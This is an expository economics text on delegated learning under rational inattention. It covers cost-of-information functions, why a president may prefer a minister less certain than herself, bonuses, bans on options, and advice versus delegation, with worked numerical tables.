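Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, started from the idea that information should have a constant marginal cost, as many ordinary goods do. They asked for a cost with these properties:

- Two signals that are equally informative cost the same.
- Two independent signals cost the sum of their separate costs, so calling 100 customers costs ten times as much as calling ten.
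- A signal that succeeds with probability one-half, and otherwise yields nothing, costs half as much as one that always succeeds.

These properties, together with a condition that rules out sudden jumps, determine the formula apart from some constants. The formula uses likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a finding is in one state than in another. For each pair of states, we take the average logarithm of this ratio when the first state is true, multiply it by a constant that reflects how hard the two states are to tell apart, and add up the results.

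With two states and the same constant λ in both directions, the cost of a study with two findings simplifies to

λ × (P(R|r) + P(L|l) − 1) × ln[P(R|r)/(1 − P(R|r)) × P(L|l)/(1 − P(L|l))].

The cost of a test does not depend on the minister's prior, so if λ is 0.1, the test that is right 90 per cent of the time costs everyone 0.1 × 0.8 × ln 81, or 0.352.

Pomatto and colleagues compare the entropy cost with the log-likelihood ratio cost using a coin that lands heads either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the time, with both equally likely. One flip reduces entropy by 0.193, and no number of flips can reduce it by more than the initial entropy of 0.693. A million flips therefore cost less than four times as much as one under the entropy cost, but a million times as much under the log-likelihood ratio cost. Under the latter, learning the coin's bias with certainty would be infinitely costly.

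This makes sense if the two costs describe different activities. Pomatto and colleagues compare reading a newspaper, which takes attention, with producing one, which takes reporters. The mental effort Senkov has in mind better fits a minister who, like the newspaper reader, has to understand existing reports. If the minister has to send people out to collect the evidence, the log-likelihood ratio cost is more plausible.

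A further criticism of the entropy cost applies only when there are more than two states. Suppose people see 100 red and blue dots and must say which colour has more dots. If every number of blue dots is equally likely, apart from an exact tie, an entropy cost implies that they will do as well with 51 blue dots as with 99. In practice, people find close cases harder. The log-likelihood ratio cost can allow for this because each pair of states has its own constant, which can be larger for states that are more alike. The problem doesn't arise in the president's choice between a tax cut and no cut, which has only two states, but it would in a choice between many possible tax rates.

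### The best minister under other costs

Senkov solved the two-action problem numerically for both costs, with λ set to 0.5 and 1 for channel capacity and to 0.1 and 0.5 for the log-likelihood ratio cost. In every case, the president's best minister had a prior between one-half and her own, unless her prior was too extreme. If it was, she did best to act on her first opinion or appoint someone who would.

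The next table covers a president with a prior of 0.7. The last column gives the prior above which a president gains nothing from any minister's study. The values of λ for the log-likelihood ratio cost are not comparable with the others because the formulas measure different things.

| Cost of learning | λ | Best minister's prior | Accuracy, aligned minister | Accuracy, best minister | Prior above which no study helps |
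|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.881 | 0.892 | 0.98 |
| Channel capacity | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.97 |
| Entropy | 1 | 0.60 | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.88 |
| Channel capacity | 1 | 0.60 | 0.716 | 0.765 | 0.87 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.737 | 0.780 | 0.87 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 0.5 | Any above 0.56 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.62 |

At the same λ, the president gains more by giving up the aligned minister under channel capacity than under an entropy cost. When λ is 0.5, the gain is 3 percentage points under channel capacity and 1.2 under an entropy cost. The best minister does about equally well under both, but the aligned minister does worse under channel capacity because being fairly sure already no longer lowers his cost of learning. This supports Senkov's view that the entropy cost's dependence on the prior does not produce the result. In this example, that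 dependence makes the benefit of a less certain minister look smaller.

In the last row, information is so costly that only ministers with priors between 0.44 and 0.56 study. Even a minister with a prior of 0.5 is right only 56 per cent of the time. The president does better to appoint someone who will cut taxes without studying first.

The square-root rule no longer holds exactly under the new costs. Under channel capacity, the best minister's prior moves from 0.58 to 0.60 as λ rises from 0.5 to 1, whereas under an entropy cost it stays at 0.604. The president therefore needs some idea of how hard the question is to study before she can choose the best minister. In this example, though, she would lose little or nothing by using the square-root rule.

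The rule fails partly because ministers with different priors no longer stop at the same beliefs. With the log-likelihood ratio cost and λ at 0.1, a minister who starts at 0.5 gives up on the tax cut when his belief falls to 0.25, while one who starts at 0.7 gives up at 0.28.

Senkov computed these results numerically rather than proving them. He found the president's problem under channel capacity too hard to solve with algebra, and under the log-likelihood ratio cost he had to solve even the minister's problem numerically. The solutions cover only two states, two actions, and two values of λ for each cost, so the pattern could differ for another cost or for a choice among many actions.

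### Why the pattern survives

Still, the earlier argument for a small difference of opinion works for many other costs. It requires only that a slightly less certain minister chooses a slightly more expensive study, which must then also be more accurate under the president's beliefs. If the cost doesn't depend on the prior, we also don't need to decide whose prior to use when measuring it.

The last step is to check that less certain ministers choose more expensive studies. Under channel capacity they do, because Nimark and Sundaresan show that their complacency effect, in which people with surer beliefs choose less informative signals, always holds there. Calculation shows the same pattern for the log-likelihood ratio cost with λ at 0.1, where the chosen study costs 0.115 for a minister at even odds, 0.097 for one at 0.6 and 0.033 for one at 0.7.

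As with the entropy cost, the argument applies only when the aligned minister already studies. It also doesn't determine how far the minister's beliefs should differ from the president's, because that depends on how fast the tilt grows, which varies across cost functions.

Economists are still adding to the list of plausible costs. Bordoli and Iijima (2025), in *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence*, relax the requirement that independent signals together cost exactly the sum of their separate costs, so that they may cost less. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) extends the conditions that Matějka and McKay found for an entropy cost to a broader family of costs. These conditions describe what a given minister would do, so the extension may make the president's problem solvable with algebra in more cases.

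Recent work on delegated learning has moved in the same direction, though mainly to study incentives. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) allows for any cost in a general class of smooth functions, including the entropy cost and the log-likelihood ratio cost. In its simplest version, each belief that the expert might end up with is assigned a number, and the cost of a study is the average of these numbers over the beliefs it leads to. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) considers an intermediary who privately chooses a costly experiment, and studies which experiments a principal can bring about with payments that depend on the action taken. It first gives geometric conditions for getting the experiment she wants, then works out the case of an entropy cost in more detail. These papers show that a theory of delegated learning need not rely on one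 cost function, but they study how to reward the expert rather than the president's question of whom to appoint.

### When the president shares the cost

So far the president has ignored the minister's effort. She may have reason to care about it, for instance because a minister who spends months on taxes neglects other business. Suppose she subtracts some share of his learning cost from her own payoff, while he still considers the whole cost when deciding what to study.

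If she bears the full cost of learning and values it at her own prior, she and the aligned minister have the same objective, so he is her best choice. This is true for any cost function and any limits on what the minister can learn.

If she bears less than the full cost, her payoff is

(accuracy − full cost) + (1 − her share) × full cost.

The aligned minister makes the first part as large as possible, so replacing him with a minister whose beliefs differ very slightly hardly changes it. A slightly less certain minister chooses a more expensive study, which raises the second part. Some difference of opinion therefore still helps her, provided that the aligned minister was studying and she didn't start at even odds.

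These are the president's payoffs from each of several ministers when her prior is 0.8, learning has an entropy cost, and x = 9. The cost is calculated using her own prior.

| Minister's prior | She bears none of the cost | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.820 |
| 0.75 | 0.915 | 0.867 | 0.819 |
| 0.71 | 0.921 | 0.868 | 0.816 |
| 0.667 | 0.923 | 0.867 | 0.812 |

When she bears half the cost, the prior of her best minister rises from 0.667 to about 0.71, roughly a third of the way to her own. The gain from choosing him over the aligned minister falls from 2.25 percentage points to about 0.8.

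If the aligned minister would not study at all, the president can lose the benefit of appointing one who disagrees with her even if she bears only part of the cost of learning. In the all-or-nothing example, a president with a belief of 0.85 gains 0.15 in accuracy by appointing someone who will learn the truth at a cost of 0.2. If she bears more than three-quarters of that cost, she is better off with a minister who agrees with her and learns nothing.

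The result also depends on her valuing the cost at her own prior. Suppose instead that she has to reimburse the minister for the cost of his study as calculated at his prior, and that he still chooses his study as if he bore the cost himself. Under an entropy cost, she then pays a more confident minister less, both because he studies less and because he assigns a lower cost to any given amount of study. Her best choice is a minister whose prior is about 0.84, which makes him more confident than she is. He is right 87.7 per cent of the time and puts his cost at 0.052, which leaves her with 0.825, compared with 0.820 from the aligned minister. The result reverses because the entropy cost depends on the prior. With channel capacity or the log-likelihood ratio cost, she and the minister would agree on the cost of his study, and the aligned minister would again be best.

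## Payments, preferences and banned actions as alternatives

A president can't use the square-root rule if all her candidates hold the same beliefs. She could instead pay the minister to behave differently, look for one with different preferences, or forbid some of his options. Senkov compares each of these with choosing a minister based on his beliefs.

### Bonuses for particular actions

Suppose again that the president is 80 per cent sure that a tax cut would help and that x is 9, but that the only minister available shares her prior. He would be right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 92.25 per cent for a minister who is two-thirds sure, because he lets through too many harmful cuts. She therefore promises him a bonus whenever he leaves taxes alone, whether or not that proves right. If the bonus is about 0.249, where a right decision is worth 1, he behaves exactly like the minister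 who is two-thirds sure.

The bonus changes how sure he wants to be before he stops studying. Without it, he stops when he is 90 per cent sure either way. With it, he leaves taxes alone when he is only 82 per cent sure that a cut would do harm, but he gives up the bonus and cuts them only when he is 95 per cent sure that a cut would help. The president herself would hold these same beliefs after each finding of the minister at two-thirds.

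This works in general because the logit rule weights each action by its overall frequency times exp(payoff/λ). A bonus of t on one action multiplies that action's weight by exp(t/λ) in every state. An agent without the bonus would behave the same way if we multiplied his overall frequency for that action by the same factor and then rescaled all his frequencies to add up to 1. With state-matching payoffs, for any frequencies there is a prior that produces them, so for any set of bonuses there is a prior that has the same effect.

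In the example, the aligned minister with the bonus expects to leave taxes alone 19.25 per cent of the time. Multiplying this by exp(0.249/0.455), or about 1.73, and rescaling gives 29.2 per cent, the frequency the minister at two-thirds expects. The two ministers are equivalent in their decision rules, meaning the probability of each action in each state, but they expect different frequencies because they disagree about how likely the states are.

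Conversely, bonuses can reproduce any decision rule that a choice of prior can. Senkov shows this using a result on quotas from a 2021 paper by Andrei Matveenko and Sergei Mikhalishchev. If the minister made many such decisions, the president could also get the same result with a quota, by requiring him to leave taxes alone in 19.25 per cent of them.

For two actions, Senkov gives the bonus as a formula. Let A be the minister's odds against a tax cut helping, (1 − m)/m, and let B be the best minister's odds against it, √((1 − p)/p). The bonus for leaving taxes alone is then

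λ × ln[(A + xB)/(xA + B)].

If the result is negative, the minister should get the bonus for cutting taxes instead. The table applies the formula to several ministers, each of whom is right 92.25 per cent of the time with the bonus.

| Minister's prior | Bonus needed | Action that earns it | Expected cost to the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.52 | Cutting taxes | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Cutting taxes | 0.20 |
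| 0.667 | None | None | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | Leaving taxes alone | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | Leaving taxes alone | 0.14 |

Even the minister at 0.3, whom the president should not otherwise appoint, becomes as good as the best one if he has enough reason to cut taxes. Senkov concludes that an agent's uncertainty about the state matters less than his uncertainty about which action to take. A minister can be nearly certain that a tax cut would do harm and still investigate thoroughly if he very much wants to make one.

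Bonuses are harder to get right than beliefs because the right bonus depends on λ, while the best minister's prior doesn't. The aligned minister's bonus would be 0.31 if λ were twice as large and 0.15 if λ were half as large, so the president has to know how hard the subject is to study in order to set it.

### Paying for the bonus

The president pays the aligned minister a bonus of 0.249 whenever he leaves taxes alone, at an expected cost of 0.048. The bonus raises her accuracy by only 0.0225. If a unit of money is worth as much to her as a unit of accuracy, she would rather have the aligned minister without the bonus.

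A smaller bonus of about 0.04 does slightly better. The minister's accuracy is then 0.907 and the expected cost is just under 0.006, which leaves the president about 0.001 better off than with no bonus. That is close to the most she can gain by paying him in this way. A minister at two-thirds would give her the full 0.0225 without a bonus.

These costs depend on Senkov's assumption that the agent gets a fixed salary that nobody can renegotiate, and that the principal can add to it but not reduce it. Economists call the ban on reductions limited liability. If the president could cut the salary by 0.048 when she introduced the bonus, the bonus would cost her nothing on average.

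### Agents who like some actions for their own sake

A minister's preferences can replace the bonus. A minister who shares the president's forecast but has a distaste for cutting taxes worth 0.249 of a right decision will behave like the minister with the bonus, and the president pays nothing. So a president who favours tax cuts could gain from a minister who shares her beliefs but moderately dislikes tax cuts.

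A principal who can choose an agent's beliefs or preferences gains nothing from choosing both, because either one gives her the same set of decision rules. But she can use one to correct the other. For example, if every candidate dislikes tax cuts too much, she should look for one who is more confident than usual that a cut would help.

Ilinov and colleagues point out that an outside observer can't tell from a record of what a minister did in each state whether he doubted that tax cuts worked or simply disliked them. His stated confidence would help in this example, because the minister at two-thirds is always 90 per cent sure when he acts, while the aligned minister who dislikes cuts is 95 per cent sure when he makes one and 82 per cent sure when he doesn't.

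The equivalence holds for any principal's payoffs, as long as the agent starts from state-matching payoffs. With other agent payoffs it can fail, because some frequencies may not arise from any prior. In the earlier counterexample with a safe action and two risky ones, the principal could get at most 0.75 by choosing an agent for his beliefs. An agent who shared her prior but placed an extra value of 0.07 on each risky action would use both as she wished, giving her 0.81. If she had to pay him that 0.07 every time, she would be left with 0.74, about what the safe action gives her.

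### Bonuses for being right

Paying for right decisions seems more natural than paying for particular ones. If the minister gets a bonus of t for being right, a right decision is worth 1 + t to him, and he studies as if λ had fallen to λ/(1 + t). The bonus makes every minister more accurate, so one might expect the president to gain by paying it even to the best one.

But she mostly pays for decisions he would have got right anyway. A bonus of 0.1 raises the best minister's accuracy from 0.9225 to 0.936, a gain of less than 0.014, and costs her 0.094.

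Let ρ (rho) be the cost to the president of paying out one unit of money, which is worth 1 to the minister. Senkov proves that with two actions, neither the best agent nor an aligned one should get a bonus for being right if

ρ ≥ min{1, 1/(2λ)}.

When λ is 0.455, the second figure is 1.10, so the condition is that money costs the principal at least as much as it benefits the agent. The 2022 version by Ilinov and colleagues covers only the case where ρ is 1.

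Under this condition, the principal pays a bonus only to agents whose beliefs are moderately far from hers, if she pays one at all. An agent whose beliefs are close to hers already studies enough, and one at the opposite extreme would need too large a bonus before he studied at all. For a president with a prior of 0.8, when ρ is 1, the ministers who should get a bonus have priors between about 0.045 and 0.22. She should avoid appointing any of these ministers if she can, because even with the best bonus each gives her a payoff below 0.69, while she could get 0.8 by cutting taxes without any study.

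Bonuses can also make sense for ministers who are more confident than the president, but only within a narrow range. A president at 0.6 would pay one to a minister between about 0.88 and 0.90, and would gain at most about 0.01.

The result fails if money matters little enough to the president. In the example at 0.8, she would pay a small bonus to the aligned minister if ρ were below about 0.22, and to the best minister if it were below about 0.16. A government that cares a lot about a decision and little about the fee might be in this position. Senkov's condition is therefore stricter than this example needs, but some condition on how much money matters to the president is necessary.

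### An agent who cares only about his pay

The minister wants the right decision even without a bonus, but the agent in Lindbeck and Weibull's model cares only about his pay and the effort of learning. He decides whether to invest an investor's money in a project. He shares her prior, and his learning has an entropy cost. She can't observe his effort or what he has learned, so his pay can depend only on whether he invests and, if he does, on the return.

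The investor's contract has to make the agent study and then use what he learns as she would like, and these two aims conflict. If he earns a bonus for good investments and loses nothing on bad ones, he invests without studying. If she pays him too much for not investing, he never invests and again learns nothing. She therefore has to pay him for not investing and penalise him for bad investments.

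Under limited liability, the principal's largest possible penalty is to withhold the agent's whole salary. Lindbeck and Weibull find that if the agent is risk-neutral and is getting more than he needs to accept the job, the best contract pays him nothing after the worst return. Above some level of return, his pay rises with the return, but at a falling rate. In one of their illustrations, he loses his whole salary if the return is below about 5 per cent, loses part of it if the return is between 5 and 36 per cent, and earns a bonus above that.

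A salary with shares in the project gives the agent too little reason to learn, and a salary with options includes no penalty. Combining all three works better. Even the best contract usually leaves the agent's interests somewhat different from the principal's when he decides, because she relies more on bonuses than she would if she could impose larger penalties.

Lindbeck and Weibull also find that the investor may do best to pay the agent more than the minimum he would accept. With a lower salary, the agent would have less to lose and might study too little or take bad risks. This is one reason for generous executive pay that does not depend on executives' bargaining power or on competition for talent.

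The same paper finds that an agent is worth hiring only if he can learn at a much lower cost than the investor can. For example, suppose the minister shares the president's prior of 0.8 and cares only about money and effort, and she pays him a bonus for each right decision, with ρ at 1. She would do better with him than by cutting taxes without study only if he could learn at less than an eighth of the cost assumed so far.

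Lindbeck and Weibull's contract has one practical advantage over Senkov's bonus for being right, in that the investor never needs to know what a rejected project would have earned. To pay the minister for being right, the president would have to find out whether a rejected tax cut would have helped.

### Forbidding the compromise

Principals who can't pay for results can often still limit an agent's options. When the agent is already informed and wants something different from the principal, the usual advice is to forbid extreme choices. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) showed that it can be better to forbid moderate choices when the agent hasn't learned anything yet.

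His opening example has three states and three actions, say no tax cut, a moderate cut and a large cut. The principal and the agent differ only in that the agent alone bears the cost of learning. Each extreme option is right with probability 3/8 and the moderate one with probability 1/4. A right choice is worth zero to both, and each loses 4 if the choice misses by one step and 16 if it misses by two. The agent can learn the state for certain at a cost of c.

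If the agent learns nothing, he chooses the moderate cut, which is never far wrong, and expects to lose 3. Learning the state is therefore worth 3 to him. If the principal forbids the moderate cut, an uninformed agent has to guess which extreme cut to choose and expects to lose 7. An informed agent still loses 4 when the moderate cut would have been right, so he expects to lose 1. Learning the state is now worth 6 to him.

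| Agent's cost of learning | Principal's payoff with no ban | With the moderate cut banned |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Between 3 and 6 | −3 | −1 |
| Above 6 | −3 | −7 |

The ban helps the principal only in the middle range. Below it, the agent would have learned anyway, and above it, he guesses despite the ban. In the middle range she gains 2, but the agent loses, and his loss exceeds her gain when c is above 4. If c is below 4, she could compensate him and both would be better off.

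Szalay suggests that some institutions work this way. A judge has to convict or acquit even when the evidence is unclear, and so has more reason to examine it carefully. Political science departments, in his account, must either reject a job candidate or pay for a campus visit, while economics departments can also hold a preliminary interview. These cases fit the theory, but they don't show that anyone designed the rules for this purpose.

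The principal must also be able to keep to the ban. If the agent learns nothing, both would prefer the moderate cut, and if he expects her to allow it, he has no extra reason to learn. Szalay thinks the theory applies where rules are hard to change case by case, as in the law, or where the principal has a reputation to protect.

### When a ban is worth its cost

Szalay's main model has a continuous range of actions, as in the earlier choice of a tax cut's size. Here every size from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be best, and the loss is the squared distance between the chosen size and the best one. The minister's effort e again costs him c(e) and is his chance of learning the best size; otherwise he learns nothing.

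Suppose the president forbids sizes within a small distance d of 0.5, the size an uninformed minister would choose. If the minister learns nothing, the ban adds d² to the loss. If he learns the best size, the ban matters only when that size is forbidden, so it adds only about d³ to the average loss, which is much smaller than d² when d is small. The ban therefore makes learning worth almost d² more to him.

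His effort rises by about d²/c″(e), where c″ measures how fast the marginal cost of effort, c′, increases. Each unit of effort is worth c′(e) to the president, because the minister works until his marginal cost equals the benefit of learning, and she gets the same benefit. She gains d² × c′(e)/c″(e) from his extra effort and loses d² whenever he fails, which happens with probability 1 − e. A small ban therefore pays if

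c′(e)/c″(e) > 1 − e,

where e is the effort he would choose with no ban.

With one of Szalay's cost functions, the minister learns the best size with probability 1 − exp(−g/κ), where g is his gain from learning it and κ (kappa) measures how costly effort is. With no ban, g is 1/12, and the condition holds if κ is below 1/12. When κ equals 1/12, he succeeds 63 per cent of the time, and he succeeds more often when κ is lower. The president should therefore use a small ban only on a minister who usually learns the best size, because she would suffer the punishment too often herself if he usually failed.

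Szalay finds that limiting the agent's choices makes sense only when he cares a moderate amount about the decision. An agent who cares very little would need too strong an incentive, and one who cares a great deal needs none.

### Why a biased agent makes a ban cheaper

The ban hurts the president as well as the minister, because when he learns nothing, they both want the size she has forbidden. Ball and Gao (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2024) show that she can reduce this harm by choosing someone who wants a slightly larger size than she does.

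Their model keeps Szalay's learning technology but adds a bias. An agent with a bias of 0.02 always prefers a size 0.02 larger than the principal's ideal. The principal first announces which decisions she will allow. The agent then chooses his effort, finds out whether he has succeeded, and picks an allowed decision. The table gives the results for κ = 0.05.

| Minister's bias | Sizes banned | Chance that he learns the best size | President's expected loss |
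|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 81% | 0.0157 |
| 0.02 | None | 81% | 0.0161 |
| None | 0.38 to 0.62 | 86% | 0.0151 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 86% | 0.0149 |

Without a ban, the bias only does harm. If the president uses a ban, she can shift the forbidden range by 0.02 so that it is centered on 0.52, the size the biased minister would choose if he learned nothing. He then has as much reason to learn as the unbiased minister. If he fails to learn, he is indifferent between 0.40 and 0.64, and the president can make him choose 0.40 by extending the ban slightly at the top. That is closer to her preferred 0.5 than the 0.38 she gets from the unbiased minister.

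Ball and Gao prove that if losses are quadratic, the distribution of states is symmetric about its mean, and Szalay's inequality holds for an unbiased agent, the principal strictly prefers an agent with any sufficiently small constant bias to an unbiased one. A small bias reduces the loss after a failure in proportion to the size of the bias, but adds only the square of the bias to the loss after a success.

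The benefit is limited. In the uniform example, the principal's favourite bias is at most about 0.045, compared with the 0.5 she would tolerate in an informed agent.

The paper also describes the best set of allowed decisions for each bias. This set always excludes the decision the agent would prefer before learning anything. If the bias is small (at most 0.25 in the uniform example), the principal leaves a gap around that decision and caps how high the agent can go. If the bias is larger, she may set the cap below that decision, leaving no gap. In a few cases, when learning is very costly, she adds one isolated option higher than either of them would ideally want in any state. The agent takes it only if he learns that the state is very high, and the prospect of using it encourages him to learn.

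Both this result and the square-root rule imply that the principal should choose an agent who differs from her, but for different reasons. Ball and Gao's agent has no more reason to learn than an unbiased one under an equivalent ban, and the principal gains because his failures do her less harm. The minister at two-thirds learns more because of what he believes, and the president does not have to restrict him. Ball and Gao's explanation also requires some chance that the agent learns little, and they leave flexible learning to future work.

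### Why bans do not help when each action is simply right or wrong

With state-matching payoffs, the president has no reason to ban any option if the minister shares her prior. This is obvious when the choice is between a tax cut and no cut, because banning either option leaves nothing to decide. With more options, we need an argument, because a ban could push the minister to study the ones that remain.

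In the earlier choice between an income tax cut, a sales tax cut and no cut, the president gives the options probabilities of 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14 of being right, and x is 9.

| Option banned | Options the aligned minister takes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Income tax cut, sales tax cut | 83.6% |
| Income tax cut | Sales tax cut, no cut | 32.1% |
| Sales tax cut | Income tax cut | 64.3% |
| No cut | Income tax cut, sales tax cut | 83.6% |

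Banning the income tax cut makes the minister consider an option he had ignored, but it forces him to choose wrongly in the 64 per cent of cases where the income tax cut is right.

If the aligned minister considers K options whose probabilities add up to S, his accuracy is

x × S/(K + δ),

where δ is again x − 1. He adds an option whenever its probability is greater than S/(K + δ), which is exactly when adding it raises this ratio. So the set he chooses is the one with the highest accuracy among all the sets open to him. A ban can only remove some of these sets from his choice.

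Ilinov and colleagues prove the same result by restoring banned actions one at a time. Their proof assumes that the agent keeps considering all his other options when he gets one back, which isn't always true. In this example, a minister who regains the income tax cut stops considering the option of no cut. The argument from the highest ratio doesn't need this assumption, and their conclusion still holds.

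A president who has chosen the best minister gains nothing from a ban either. A ban stops the minister from ever taking one action, and she could already have chosen a minister who would never take it if that had suited her. A ban can help when the minister is badly chosen. For example, a president at 0.8 who is stuck with the minister at 0.3 does slightly better by forbidding him to leave taxes alone, which amounts to taking the decision away from him.

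Bans fail here because of the payoffs, not because the minister learns flexibly. Szalay's moderate cut is a compromise that is never far wrong, but state-matching payoffs leave no such compromise to ban, because each option is worthless in every state but its own. In the earlier counterexample, the safe action is a compromise, and the agent who shares the principal's prior takes it without studying. If she bans it, he studies which risky action to take, and her payoff rises from 0.74 to 0.81. Once he has studied, she has no reason to lift the ban, because the risky action he then favours is worth more to both of them than the safe one. But if he came to her without having studied, she would have to refuse him the safe action even though both of them would prefer it.

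## When the agent advises and the principal decides

A president may want a minister's findings without letting him decide. Suppose he can only recommend an action, and she then chooses. She starts from a different prior, so she may prefer the other action even after hearing him, and overrule him. If he expects this, he has less reason to study, or a reason to study something else. She might then no longer have a reason to appoint someone less sure than she is.

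### Why she follows the best minister

Suppose again that x is 9, the president is 80 per cent sure that a tax cut would help, and her best minister is two-thirds sure. In the version that Senkov analyses, she hears his recommendation but sees neither the study nor its result. She can infer his finding from the recommendation, so, as before, she is 94.7 per cent sure that he is right when he recommends a cut and 81.8 per cent sure when he advises against one. She therefore follows him in both cases. Because his recommendation has the same effect as a decision, he orders the same study as before, and she is right 92.25 per cent of the time.

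This works for other priors too. Under the square-root rule, the president's odds that a cut would help are always √(p/(1 − p)) times the minister's, which are 1/x when he advises against it. So she accepts that advice if

√(p/(1 − p)) < x.

The best minister studies only under the same condition, so she never wants to reject what he has found.

With more than two options, her probabilities after he recommends action i are proportional to √p(j) for each state j he considers, except that the figure for state i is multiplied by x. In the earlier choice between an income tax cut, a sales tax cut and no cut, the square roots are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. She is 90 per cent sure that the minister is right when he recommends an income tax cut, 82 per cent sure when he recommends a sales tax cut and 64 per cent sure when he recommends no cut, while he is 82 per cent sure every time. She is least sure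 of the advice to make no cut, but after hearing it she still prefers no cut to either tax cut.

She would reject advice for the least likely option only if √(p(1)/p(K)) were above x. But the minister considers that option only if the square roots of all K ratios p(i)/p(K) add up to less than K + δ. The other K − 1 square roots are each at least 1, so √(p(1)/p(K)) must be less than 1 + δ, which equals x. Senkov uses this to prove that some equilibrium with advice has the same minister, study and decisions as delegation. In the proof, he wrongly assigns zero probability to states whose right action the minister never recommends, but these states are too unlikely to make her overrule the minister.

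Keeping the final say also protects a president who has chosen her minister badly. If the minister who starts at 0.3 made the decision, the result would be worse than with no study at all. As an adviser he can't do this damage, because she would cut taxes whatever he said.

### When she ignores good advisers

Advice works only if both sides expect it to. If the president expects the minister's recommendation to be uninformed, she ignores it and cuts taxes. If he expects her to ignore it, he doesn't study, so her expectation is correct. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. In it, she would lose the 12.25 percentage points of accuracy that the best minister adds, a risk she doesn't face under delegation.

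There are also equilibria in which the principal ignores only some of the agent's advice. Suppose the president would ignore any recommendation to make no cut. The best minister in the three-option example would then investigate only which tax to cut, and his accuracy would fall from 86.2 to 84.4 per cent.

Senkov leaves open whether another equilibrium could be better for the president than delegation. If she always responds to a given recommendation with the same action, the minister is in effect choosing from a list of actions she is willing to take. She could give him the same list by delegating and banning every other action. But as shown earlier, no ban helps a president who can pick the best minister, so advice could be better than delegation only if she sometimes responded at random.

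All this depends on each action being simply right or wrong. The president and the minister can disagree about whether the probability is 82 or 90 per cent and still want the same action. If they were choosing the size of a tax cut, the president would adjust the minister's recommendation towards her own opinion, and he would know that she would.

### An adviser who has to persuade

Che and Kartik study this second kind of decision. Suppose the president must choose the size of a tax cut, measured in points above or below the size she would pick without evidence. She and the minister both lose the square of the distance between her choice and the best size. Both think the best size follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same variance, but the minister's average is d higher than hers.

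The minister chooses how likely he is to find evidence, and a higher probability takes more effort. If he succeeds, he sees a figure s, which is the best size plus a random error. He can show it to her or pretend to have found nothing, but he can't falsify it.

Each of them would respond to the evidence by choosing

w × s + (1 − w) × own prior average,

where w is the variance of the best size divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Evidence therefore reduces their disagreement from d to (1 − w)d. Suppose for now that the president always sees whatever he finds. Evidence is then worth

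(fall in variance) + d² − (1 − w)²d²

to him. The fall in variance is worth the same to every minister. The rest is the motive to persuade. Without evidence, the president will choose a size that he thinks is too small by d, and he expects evidence to bring her most of the way to his view. She expects the same evidence to bring him round to hers, but his expectation is what makes him work.

If both variances are 1, w is one-half and the fall in variance is worth 0.5. For a minister who wants a cut half a point larger than the president does, persuasion adds 0.19.

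### The cost of silence

When the minister can hide what he finds, he has a second motive to look for evidence. He would like to hide evidence for a somewhat smaller cut, because the president would respond to it more strongly than he thinks she should. She knows this, so when he claims to have found nothing, she suspects he is hiding something and chooses a slightly smaller cut. Che and Kartik call this response prejudice, though it is rational. It hurts even a minister who really has found nothing, and he can avoid it by finding evidence he is willing to show.

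We can work out the size of these effects if we assume that finding evidence with probability e costs the minister e². In the table, we use the president's beliefs to calculate both the share of evidence withheld and her loss. Without an adviser, her expected loss would be 1.

| | Minister who agrees with her | Minister who wants half a point more |
|---|---|---|
| Value to him of finding evidence | 0.50 | 0.73 |
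| Chance that he finds it | 25% | 37% |
| Share of evidence he withholds | None | 26% |
| President's expected loss | 0.875 | 0.825 |

The second minister hides figures between about 0.07 and 1.07 points below the size she had planned. He reveals any lower figure, because after seeing it he too believes the cut should be much smaller. The motive to avoid suspicion adds only 0.04 to the value of evidence here, much less than the motive to persuade does.

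If both ministers had a fixed 25 per cent chance of finding evidence, the second would be worse for her, with a loss of 0.880. Che and Kartik prove that a like-minded adviser is always best for the principal when effort is fixed, but that some difference of opinion is better when advisers choose their effort. When the difference d is small, the motive to persuade grows with d². The range of evidence the adviser hides grows with d, but hidden evidence near the edge of that range hardly affects her choice, so her loss from hidden evidence grows only with d³. Halving a small d therefore cuts the benefit to a quarter and the harm to about an eighth.

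The result still holds with some complications. Even if the president has to pay a minister enough to take the job, she should choose one who disagrees with her, provided she cares more about the decision, relative to money, than he does. If she tends to dismiss evidence that contradicts her, she should avoid extreme advisers, who would work less because they expect her to dismiss what they find.

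A difference in preferences is less useful to the president than a difference in beliefs. A minister who shares her forecast but likes larger cuts doesn't expect the evidence to move her toward the cut he wants, so he has no motive to persuade her. His wish to avoid suspicion still benefits her, but when the difference is small, this benefit is no larger than the harm from what he hides. In a numerical example of Che and Kartik's, the president does worse as the minister's preferences begin to differ from hers, and does better than with a like-minded minister only once the difference is very large. Beliefs and preferences were interchangeable when the minister could design his own study and each action was right or wrong, but not here.

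### Disagreement or doubt

In both theories, the principal should choose an agent who disagrees with him, but the agent's motive for learning differs. Che and Kartik's adviser gathers information because he has to convince the principal. The minister whose prior belief is two-thirds learns more because he is unsure himself, and he would do so even if he didn't need anyone's agreement.

If Che and Kartik's adviser makes the decision himself, he follows his own opinion whether or not he finds evidence, so evidence is worth only the fall in variance, 0.5, to him. He looks for it no harder than a like-minded minister would, and then chooses a size that the president thinks is wrong. She should therefore delegate only to someone who agrees with her, and she does better still by keeping the decision and choosing an adviser who differs slightly. Che and Kartik call the loss of effort complacency.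 They present it as a qualification to Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's well-known argument (1997) that giving an agent authority encourages him to become informed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, both sides want the same action when nobody has learned anything, so delegation can't make the agent complacent in this way.

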